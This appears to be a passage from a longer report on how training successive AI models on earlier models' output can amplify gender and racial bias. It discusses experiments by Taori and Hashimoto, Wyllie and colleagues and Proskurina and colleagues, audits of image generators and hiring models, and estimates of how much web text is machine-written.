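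Recursive training means training successive models partly or wholly on the output of earlier ones. It can widen a gap between groups even if nobody changes their behaviour. A woman doctor may post as many photos as ever, but if a model tags her as a nurse, the next dataset contains one fewer woman labelled as a doctor.

### A limit set by the share of human labels

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out how far a bias can grow in this way. In its setup, a developer starts with human-labelled data. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels another *k*. The developer adds both batches to the old data and trains a new model on all of it. The bias can be any average of the model's output, such as the share of people in cooking pictures whom it labels as women.

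Let δ be the most bias that training can add, so that a model's output is never more than δ away from the data it learned from. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the output then never drifts further from the original human labels, on average, than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

however many rounds follow. The proof assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the output settles at a distance *B* from the human labels. The new human examples are at a distance of zero, so the new data as a whole are at a distance of *B* × *k*/(*m* + *k*). Training adds up to δ, which brings the next model back to *B*:

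*B* = *B* × *k*/(*m* + *k*) + δ

Solving this for *B* gives the limit. The equation matches the one for a gap in the first section, with the model's share of the new labels as the feedback gain and δ replacing the outside causes.

If people and the model each supply half of the new labels (*k* = *m*), the gain is 0.5 and the limit is 2δ. If the model supplies nine in ten (*k* = 9*m*), the gain is 0.9 and the limit is 10δ. A model that adds 2 points of bias in training could end up 4 points from the human labels in the first case and 20 in the second. If people stop labelling, the gain reaches 1 and there is no limit.

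Old data slow the drift. When the model supplies 80 percent of the new labels, the limit on the bias is 5δ, but a more detailed version of the formula implies that the bias can reach only about 2.5δ by the time the dataset has grown tenfold.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula on three tasks. The first used small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training data kept growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had good reason to keep retraining.

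The bias stayed small even though these classifiers output only the most likely class. Taori and Hashimoto argue that this is because a network that fits its training data exactly tends to make mistakes in roughly the proportions found in the data. Its outputs as a whole then resemble samples from the data, which roughly preserve a group's share.

The second task used the pictures of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found that women made up a larger share of cooks in the predictions than in the data. Taori and Hashimoto picked activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the people were women, with an overall share of about 70 percent. The first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and 95 percent when it supplied half. In activities where women made up 20 to 40 percent of the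 people, their share of the predictions fell below 10 percent.

Most of this skew existed before the loop began. The first model moved women's share by 20 points, and the 16 rounds of feedback added 5 to 7 more. The share could not rise much further before reaching 100 percent. The formula did not rule out a larger skew, because a δ of 20 points gives a limit of at least 40. More human labels made little difference once each new model exaggerated so strongly.

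For the third task, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences from the web. The model generated 80 percent of the new examples over 13 rounds. They compared sampling with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result was above the limit given by their formula. They had estimated δ from the first model, and later models could add more than that.

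In the human text, 23 percent of completions were toxic, compared with only 14.5 percent for the first models. After 13 rounds, the models' rate was the same with sampling but had dropped by another 3 points with beam search. Fewer toxic sentences are welcome, but the underprediction got worse over the rounds with beam search, and mentions of a minority group could become rarer in the same way.

Training the beam-search model five times as long, until it had memorised much of its data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. The longer training also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so most developers would not want to use this remedy.

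### When people post less

Taori and Hashimoto assume that people take the same kinds of photos and start the same kinds of sentences in every round, and that only the labels or endings change. This may be reasonable for a tagging tool, which is unlikely to affect what people photograph. But it means the formula leaves out discouragement and anything else that changes what people do or post.

The formula can still give a rough estimate of how much discouragement would add to the bias. Suppose that people and a model label equally many pictures of a group, so that the limit is 2δ. If half of the human contributors give up and the model's output stays the same, *k* is twice *m* and the limit rises to 3δ. If everyone stays but people's own examples drift half as far as the model's, the feedback gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the limit from 2δ to 4δ. Human data limit the bias only as long as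 people keep supplying them and don't start to imitate the model.

### How groups disappear from generated data

Sampling keeps a group's share right on average, but a small group can still disappear by chance. Suppose that 1 percent of biographies are about members of some group, and a model writes 100 new ones, sampling at exactly that rate. The chance that none of the 100 is about a member of the group is 37 percent. If that happens, and the next model is trained only on those 100, it will have no examples from which to learn about the group. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of rare cases followed by a decline in quality.

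*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examines how training models on the output of earlier models affects groups, using pictures of coloured digits and of faces. In one kind of chain, each classifier learned from labels assigned by the previous one. In another, each image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures, and classifiers learned from the generated pictures.

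The most extreme result came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, where the task was to predict whether someone had been labelled "attractive". With both chains running, accuracy dropped by 15 percent, and within ten generations men had vanished from the generated pictures. Men made up 42 percent of the original photos, so a group doesn't have to be small or disadvantaged to disappear. On a second set of faces, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that which group will dominate is difficult to predict.

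These chains are close to a worst case. The generators were simple, and the first one already misrepresented its training photos. Each later generator was trained only on the output of the one before it, whereas real datasets mix old and new material from many sources.

A developer could easily miss such a decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier of coloured digits against the previous classifier's labels, accuracy was close to 100 percent and the groups seemed to fare almost equally. The damage was visible only when they tested against the original labels. To detect it, a company would have to keep a test set from before its models began to label the data.

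### Balancing each batch

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy that makes the training data more representative. A model learns from its data in small batches. With two groups and two possible labels, there are four combinations, so a batch of 100 examples should contain 25 of each. The method draws 125 examples and selects up to 25 of each combination. If one combination has only 10 examples, the batch includes all 10, and randomly chosen examples fill the 15 empty places.

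In chains of classifiers, the method reduced the differences between groups for both sets of digits and for CelebA. It failed on the second set of faces because the first generator produced too few faces of people who weren't white. The method was also less reliable because the tool used to identify race was right for about 80 percent of white faces but only about 45 percent of the others.

In chains of generators, the method worked better when it balanced the generators' own training data, but it could not stop the collapse. Giving a small group more places means copying its examples more often, which exposes them to more errors. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group, unlike Hashimoto and colleagues' approach to protecting badly served users.

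### Keeping the original data

The results of Wyllie and colleagues depended heavily on how much original data remained. They varied the share of generated pictures in one set of digits from 0 to 90 percent, and at higher shares accuracy was lower and less equal between groups. An even mix of real and generated pictures greatly slowed the collapse. Accuracy fell somewhat even with no generated pictures, because each classifier still learned from labels produced by the one before it.

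In some experiments, the researchers let the real half of the data change too. They selected real examples to match how often the previous classifier had given each group each label, to simulate people leaving. Real data still helped a great deal. But the researchers assumed this response and could have assumed a stronger or weaker one, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much actual departures would matter.

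What happens to old data is also important. The reasoning behind Taori and Hashimoto's formula can be used to compare three policies. Suppose that every model adds 1 point of bias in the same direction, and that each round produces as many new examples as there were at the start. The bias, in percentage points, is then:

| Training data | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
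| Only the latest model's output | 2 | 11 | 51 | Keeps growing |
| All earlier data, plus new model output | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Grows ever more slowly |
| All earlier data, plus new human and model output in equal parts | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the human data. Adding new human data then makes the remaining slow growth level off. Experiments on model collapse are consistent with this. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues both found in 2024 that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse. Those findings concern overall output quality, so a group that was already rare in the human data could still do badly.

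### A small model retrained on generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues ran their own feedback loop on text. They trained a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) on 27,752 biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with equal numbers from each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies, and they trained it on those. They repeated this for five rounds, discarding the older text each time.

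The model wrote the biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so it wrote only about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

The researchers tracked bias with several measures. The SOFA score measures how much the probability a model assigns to a stereotype depends on which gender the sentence mentions. The equal-opportunity gap summarises, in percentage points, how much more often the model recognises one gender than the other across occupations. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

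| Round | SOFA, seeded | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | SOFA, few-shot | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 0.509 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 0.509 | 13.18 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 15.84 | 42.0 | 0.510 | 16.36 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 15.37 | 39.5 | 0.783 | 18.82 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 15.90 | 35.5 | 0.791 | 15.64 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 20.37 | 33.8 | 0.742 | 13.93 | 26.9 |
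| 5 | 1.020 | 19.38 | 32.1 | 0.714 | 13.45 | 24.6 |

With seeded generation, the SOFA score doubled and the gap grew by almost half. With few-shot generation, the gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level. Another test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences. The score on this test did not rise steadily with either method. It began at 57.8 percent and ended at 55.6 percent with seeded text and 58.8 percent with few-shot text.

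Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before general ability falls, so rising bias would be an early warning of collapse. The first round with seeded text fits this well, since the bias gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved. The order is less clear in later rounds. By the third round, the MMLU score had dropped by 6.6 points while the bias gap was about the same as after the first, and the gap didn't make its biggest jump until the fourth. With few-shot text, both measures got worse from the start.

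The later fall in the few-shot gap is probably not an improvement, because the model may treat men and women more equally only by making more mistakes about both. By the fifth round, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and it picked the right one of two occupations 72 percent of the time, down from 80 percent.

The researchers also point out that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, improved throughout. But they measured it on the text the model had just trained on, so the improvement may mean only that generated biographies are more predictable than human-written ones.

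Their control experiment is stronger evidence than the order of events that generated text increases bias. After five training runs on the same human biographies, the model's MMLU score was 34.6, compared with 33.8 after five runs with seeded text (round 4 in the table). The loss of general knowledge therefore seems to come mostly from training repeatedly on only biographies. The bias does not come mostly from this repetition, because the equal-opportunity gap was 12.6 points with human text and 20.4 with seeded text.

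In another version, they restarted from the same model in every round instead of continuing with the latest one. With seeded text, the gap rose to 17.5 points in the first round and showed no clear further growth, standing at 17.9 in the fifth. With few-shot text, the gap continued to rise, from 16.4 to 18.9 points. In both cases the MMLU score fell much less than in the main version, so this version better supports the idea of a hidden rise in bias.

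The average gap conceals large differences between occupations. In the main experiment with seeded text, the model at first recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and this gap grew to 43 points. Male professors' advantage grew from 22 points to 31, but male surgeons' advantage fell from 4 points to zero after five rounds. In the test, the model only had to choose between two occupations, such as surgeon and dentist, so the result for surgeons does not mean that it would have put enough women on a recruiter's list of surgeons.

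Proskurina and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so a change of 2 or 3 points in a single round could be noise. Earlier evidence also suggests a moderate effect. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which bias grew by 15 to 30 percent as a model continued text over several generations.

### Generated pictures that add little bias

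*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) tests the expectation that a model trained on stereotyped pictures, such as Stable Diffusion's financial managers, will be more biased than one trained on photographs. The researchers took two datasets, the larger with about 2.8 million pictures, and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of the pictures with Stable Diffusion's versions. They then trained models to match pictures with text or to write captions.

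The results were mixed. As the share of generated pictures increased, the model that matched pictures with text showed a wider gap between age groups in how well it found the right picture. The gap between women and men narrowed on one dataset, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the comparisons for this model showed no clear trend. A measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one of two captioning models, but for the other it was the same at the end as at the start.

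Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the original photographs were already so skewed that the generated ones may not have made things worse. In one sample, 3,166 pictures showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion tended to blur faces, especially in groups, which made gender and age harder to learn. Newer generators may draw faces well enough to remove that accidental protection against bias.

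The experiment's design may also have helped. Chen and colleagues generated each picture from the caption of the photograph it replaced, so if a caption mentioned a woman, the generator was instructed to draw one. Human-written text therefore still determined much of who appeared, whereas a user who asks only for "a financial manager" gives the generator far more freedom. The experiment measured only one pass through the loop.

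In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for up to ten generations. They kept the original pictures, added output from at most the three latest generators, and filtered out poor pictures. Their "groups" were colours of digits, kinds of object within a broader class, and objects on typical or untypical backgrounds, rather than groups of people.

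On the coloured digits, the simplest measures of bias improved slightly, even when the colours were unevenly distributed at the start. On a harder set of everyday objects, differences between groups often shrank while accuracy fell, by up to 20 percent for the smallest model. Models pretrained on other pictures did worse, and more of them became both less accurate and less equal across groups. On the third dataset, models improved, coming to rely less on the background and more on the object.

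To explain this variety, Zhang and colleagues propose that each generation multiplies the bias by a factor *A*:

*A* = (1 − γ) × (1 + *d*)

Here γ is the model's capacity to resist bias. The term *d* combines the bias of the dataset, the poor quality of generated pictures and generators' tendency to produce mostly common cases. If *d* is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, *A* is 1.04, and the bias grows by about half over ten generations. If γ is 0.3, *A* is 0.91, and the bias shrinks by about 60 percent. The formula is a conjecture that nobody has fitted to data. It also has no term for outside causes, so the bias eventually vanishes whenever *A* is below 1. That is too optimistic if people keep adding biased examples of their own.

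### When recursive training amplifies bias

Bias grows most when a model's errors all lean in the same direction and people supply little of the new data. A developer can check the first condition before any loop exists by comparing the model's output with its training data. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, this comparison was a good early sign of whether a loop would be stable. In one loop, the first model hardly changed the share of dogs, and the loop stayed stable. In another, the first model's predictions of activities already differed from the training data by 20 points.

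The second condition is harder to check, because people rarely say which of their posts a model wrote. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers put hidden marks in the company's machine translations to recognise them later. The developer would also need to know the human share for each group. If a small language such as Greenlandic gets one new human sentence for every nine from a machine, its limit is 10δ, even if the limit for English is close to δ.

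Later training on human preferences can reduce a model's bias or introduce new bias from the raters, according to *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how training shapes models. The paper adds that no studies measure the link between imbalances in the data and a model's bias across the whole training process. A δ measured after one stage may therefore be wrong for the finished model.

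Keeping old human data limits how far a model can drift, but it also slows the correction of a gap. Suppose women make up 15 percent of the surgeons in each of nine equally large batches of biographies, and 30 percent in the tenth and most recent. If a developer trains on all ten, 16.5 percent of the surgeons in the dataset are women. Even a model that adds no bias would underpredict women's current share by almost half. Giving recent human data more weight would reduce this error, as long as the developer can tell which recent data came from people.

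## What measurements over time show outside the laboratory

In simulated retraining, researchers decide how people respond and what data each new model learns from. Outside the laboratory, developers change their methods between versions, people respond in ways nobody planned, and the labour market shifts for reasons unrelated to AI. Measuring real systems over several years could show whether biased predictions still change people's behaviour, and whether that behaviour then biases later models.

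### What would count as evidence of a complete loop

A feedback loop is complete only if a model's predictions about a group change, members of the group behave differently as a result, and a later model differs because of their behaviour.

Suppose a company updates its scoring software in half of its regions, chosen at random, and the update rates women lower. In each half, 1,000 women applied the year before. A year later, 900 apply in the updated regions and 980 in the others. The update accounts for 80 of the 100 applications lost in the updated regions, because whatever caused the drop of 20 elsewhere probably affected both halves. The company then trains one new model on each half's records and tests both on the same applicants. If the model trained on the updated regions' records underpredicts women's success by 4 points and the other by 3, the loop has added 1 point. To learn how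 much of that point comes from discouragement, the company would still have to separate the effect of women not applying from the effect of the software rejecting those who did.

A lasting gap does not prove that there is a feedback loop. By the equation from the first section, a gap settles at 4 points if outside causes add 4 points a round and there is no loop. It also settles at 4 points if outside causes add 0.8 points a round and the feedback gain is 0.8. Once the gap has settled, the records look the same in both cases.

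A gap that closes slowly isn't proof of a feedback loop either, because people keep their jobs for a long time. If 5 percent of an occupation's workers leave each year and their replacements show no gap between the groups, a 20-point gap is still 12 points after ten years. Fitting the equation to those figures would give a gain of 0.95 a year, even though no predictive model was involved.

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which skewed training pictures produce skewed output, the output strengthens users' stereotypes, and users share more skewed pictures that end up in later training data. However, the study measured only the output. It generated 1,344 pictures on three platforms, in two batches four weeks apart, to reduce the risk that a brief fluctuation explained the results. Four weeks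 is far too short to observe effects on users' stereotypes, what they share, or later training data.

### Image generators from version to version

Stable Diffusion is the easiest image generator to study over time because researchers can still run its older versions. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions using 50 pictures of each of ten occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) added a fourth version and compared pictures of 20 occupations with the American workforce.

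| Version | Released | Average share of the more common gender (Wu and colleagues) | Women's share of pictures below their share of jobs (Gupta and Brown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | October 2022 | 91.7% | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | 95.6% | 27.6 points |
| XL | July 2023 | 99.0% | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | – | 20.4 points |

Both studies found the strongest skew in XL. In Wu and colleagues' test, men made up 55 percent of the cooks in version 1.5, 72 percent in 2.1 and all in XL. The picture classifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2017 made the opposite error, labelling male cooks as women, so a model can exaggerate a small imbalance in either direction.

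A feedback loop can hardly explain this growth, even though it looks like amplification from round to round. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 came out seven weeks apart and learned from subsets of the same collection of web pictures. That was too little time for people to see the first version's images of surgeons, change their career plans and so alter the second version's data. XL's training data are not public, but its main network was also about three times as large. Skew can therefore rise over several versions for purely technical reasons, and researchers can't distinguish such a rise from a feedback loop by auditing outputs alone.

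The later improvement was uneven. Gupta and Brown found that in occupations held mainly by women, women's shortfall dropped from 46 points in XL to 26 in 3 Medium. But 98 percent of the pilots in the new version's images were men, compared with 80 to 88 percent in the older versions. The exact levels are less reliable than the comparison between versions, because software classified the gender of each face and the researchers checked only 50 of its answers by hand.

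Among newer commercial products, results vary greatly by developer. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 image generators in July 2025 and found that men made up between 47 and 73 percent of the people pictured, depending on the model. Overall, men appeared in 93 percent of pictures for jobs where they hold 81 percent of positions, and in 68 percent for evenly split jobs. In jobs held mainly by women, men made up 22.5 percent of the pictures and 17 percent of the workforce. The models exaggerated the stereotype for men's jobs but slightly softened it for women's. This looks more like a bias towards drawing men than a general exaggeration of whatever is common.

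Some image generators still have a strong gender skew. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, mostly ones in which women are the majority.

Studies of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 disagree about the direction of its bias. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared its pictures with the Finnish workforce and found women in 3 percent of the pictures for occupations split evenly between men and women, against 48 percent for Ideogram, a rival. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E favoured women. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* reports too few white men in DALL-E's pictures of critical care doctors. The studies used different occupations and prompts, but Hammad and Sowah also noticed that OpenAI was changing users' prompts before the generator received them.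 A company can switch that kind of correction on or off without training a new model, so a version number may not identify what an audit tested.

### Language models that now favour women, and some that don't

The clearest reversal comes from hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 language models would invite each of two candidates to a phone interview when their applications were identical except for the name. The pairs of applications were for about 6,000 real American entry-level jobs.

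GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a racial gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either test.

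This is strong evidence that the later models don't simply reproduce employers' past preferences. The evidence for a trend is weaker because it depends on a single model from 2023. Another audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and found that the rate at which models called back women ranged from 1.4 percent for Ministral to 87.3 percent for Gemma. Since models of similar size can differ this much, one model may not be representative of others from the same year.

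A model that favours a group in one task may disadvantage it in another. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test but suggested lower salaries for them in Born and colleagues' study. A company that used one model for both hiring and salary offers could invite more women to interviews and then pay them less. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which several generations of models recommended refusing loans to Black applicants more often than to otherwise identical white applicants.

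### How developers interrupt or overcorrect a loop

Developers can filter the training data, give some examples more weight, train the model further on preferred answers, or change a user's request before the model processes it.

Filtering training data can accidentally change a group's share of it. Stable Diffusion's developer removed adult pictures before training version 2.1. If such a filter discards 10 percent of the pictures of women and 2 percent of those of men, women's share drops from 50 to 47.9 percent. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the filter contributed to the stronger skew.

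Changing requests can easily overcorrect a bias. Gupta and Brown report that women hold 31 percent of chief executive jobs in the United States. Suppose an image generator draws women in 10 percent of its pictures of chief executives. If the company adds "a woman" to half of the requests for these pictures, women appear in 55 percent of them. Adding it to 23 percent of the requests would match women's share of the jobs.

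Corrections also differ in how they affect the feedback gain. If a developer holds the share of women in the output at a target, this round's data no longer affect that share, and the loop stops. If the developer only shifts the output by a set amount, the gain stays the same, and the loop multiplies the correction as it would any other outside cause. In the first section's example, with a gain of 0.5 and outside causes of 2 points, a correction of 1 point per round lowers the final gap from 4 points to 2. A correction of 3 points overshoots, leaving the group overrepresented by 2 points.

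The usual explanation for the reversal in hiring is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave. Gao and colleagues favour this explanation, but they tested only finished models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) notes that most research does the same and therefore can't show at which stage a bias appears or disappears. It cites one study whose results suggest overcompensation in favour of women, and another in which modern models exaggerated stereotypes when deciding whom a pronoun referred to. Post-training may therefore correct the behaviour developers test for but leave other associations in place.

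Sometimes a much simpler correction works. Public Citizen reports that in the mortgage experiment, telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and greatly reduced the gap in interest rates. But a correction like this lasts only as long as every company that uses the model includes the instruction.

A developer can also stop a loop before it starts. Amazon abandoned an experimental CV-screening tool in 2018 after its own checks revealed gender bias. If companies tend to drop their most biased systems, those still in use will look less biased than the technology as a whole. A good audit result for a corrected model also doesn't show that its training data have improved, because women's share of the training text could fall for years while post-training keeps the answers balanced.

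### Whether models lag behind social change

Even a model that represents old text accurately will reflect an out-of-date labour market. Garg and colleagues (2018) studied this with word embeddings, an early technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" than to those for "she", the text associates engineers with men. They trained separate embeddings on text from different decades of the twentieth century and compared them with census records. An occupation's association with women changed as women's share of that occupation changed.

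The lag from keeping old training data could also affect the occupation itself. Suppose women's share of an occupation rises by half a point a year, and the model describes the occupation as it was eight years ago, so its estimate of that share is always 4 points too low. If a tenth of that error carries over into who joins the occupation, women's share keeps rising at the same pace but stays 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise be. It therefore reaches any given level about ten months late, a delay that ends once the occupation stops changing.

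Most audits compare a model with a single year of employment figures, so they can't distinguish a lag behind the labour market from other kinds of skew. A lag clearly can't explain all of the skew. Women made up 17 percent of the teachers in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, although they hold 74 percent of teaching jobs in the United States and have been the majority of American schoolteachers for more than a century. The models that favour women and Black candidates in hiring tests don't resemble an earlier labour market either.

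Researchers could measure the lag directly by taking occupations in which women's share has changed a lot and finding the year whose employment figures best match each model's associations. If that year advanced by less than the time between successive models, the lag would be growing.

### Lending before and after automation

Changes in real decisions are better evidence than tests with invented applicants. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, the American government's pandemic support for small businesses. Private lenders bore no credit risk but decided which firms to serve. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial animosity. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms.

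That before-and-after comparison makes it more likely that automation narrowed the gap. Howell and colleagues also considered whether Black owners applied differently, had fewer existing ties to banks, ran weaker firms or committed fraud more often, but none of these fully explained the result. They say automation had this effect because it made small loans worthwhile, extended banks' reach to new areas and removed biased people from the decision.

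The finding is weaker evidence about predictive models. Lenders bore no credit risk, so they had no reason to forecast who would repay and little opportunity to underpredict repayment by Black owners. The programme was also temporary, and the study did not examine how the programme's records affected any later model. Like the experiments on who applies for jobs, the finding supports the conclusion that the effect of an automated system depends on the people it replaces.

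In ordinary lending, where risk matters, automation can leave a racial gap in approvals. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that government underwriting software that doesn't consider race still approves minority applicants less often, because they tend to have lower credit scores and more debt. Such risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving only 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. But a comparison at one moment can't show why the scores differ. The difference may reflect unequal incomes, earlier refusals or both.

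Evidence that a system widened a gap after its introduction is harder to find. Gao and colleagues cite Fuster and co-authors (2022), who found that machine learning can predict credit risk more accurately and still increase racial disparities, because some groups gain more than others from the better predictions. Fuster and co-authors compared prediction methods using past mortgages, so they did not observe borrowers before and after a bank switched methods. In hiring, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that the tools widened any gap.

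None of these studies follows one population through all three changes in the test for a complete loop. Howell and colleagues observed a change in decisions, but not whether more Black owners then applied for other loans. The audits of image generators and language models measured changes in output but did not study the people who saw it. The Los Angeles policing trial compared real patrols but did not follow the software through years of retraining. The complete loop therefore remains an inference from separate evidence, most of it from different groups and systems.

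### How much of the web machines now write

The share of training data that comes from models limits how strongly one model's output can affect the next model's data. Several teams have estimated this share for web text using detectors, programs that predict from a page's wording whether AI wrote or edited it.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language sites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages of any age from Common Crawl, an archive many AI developers use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl, but included all languages and corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors.

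| Study | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 33% |

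Both estimates for recent pages are 35 percent, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and those pages may not be typical. The estimates for English pages of any age are much further apart, at 10 and 33 percent. The detector used for the lower estimate misses roughly 30 percent of AI text in English, but correcting for this would raise the estimate only to about 14 percent. The rest of the difference must come from how the studies chose pages and how much AI editing they counted. A cautious reading is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text, and that the share is rising quickly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share for all languages has grown by 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

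Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a rough limit on how far a bias can grow for these shares. If models permanently supplied 24 percent of the new data, the bias could reach about 1.3 times what one round of training adds. At 35 percent, the limit is about 1.5 times, so the loop is still modest. The calculation treats all AI text as if it came from one model with one bias, but it comes from many models and people edit some of it. Dolezal and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether models degrade in the same way when they learn from a mixture of other models' text.

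Text in a training set also differs from text on the web. AI text is least common on the most widely linked sites, at 12 percent, and on American government and university sites, at about 6 percent. A developer who favours such sources gets a higher share of human-written text than the web as a whole contains. Post-training depends even less on web pages, because developers mostly produce new data for it.

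There was almost no AI text before 2022, so stereotypes in models trained before then, including the hiring bias of GPT-3.5-turbo, came almost entirely from human writing. Later models moved away from that bias as AI text spread. This doesn't show that the AI text was harmless, because developers were changing their training at the same time, but any effect it had in that test was too small to outweigh their corrections.

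The uncertainty is much greater for smaller languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of pages with no English contain AI text, but their detector catches only about 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English. They had to pool those languages, so the average could hide a case like Greenlandic, where machine text overwhelmed a whole site.

A developer who uses a detector to remove AI text from a dataset could create a new representation gap. On pages from before 2022, which people had almost certainly written, the same detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. In a dataset with 36 human-written English-only pages for every 25 human-written bilingual ones, deleting every flagged page would reduce the bilingual share of these pages from 41 to 34 percent. The filter would weaken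 the feedback loop through machine-made text, but the next model would learn from fewer pages by people who write in more than one language.
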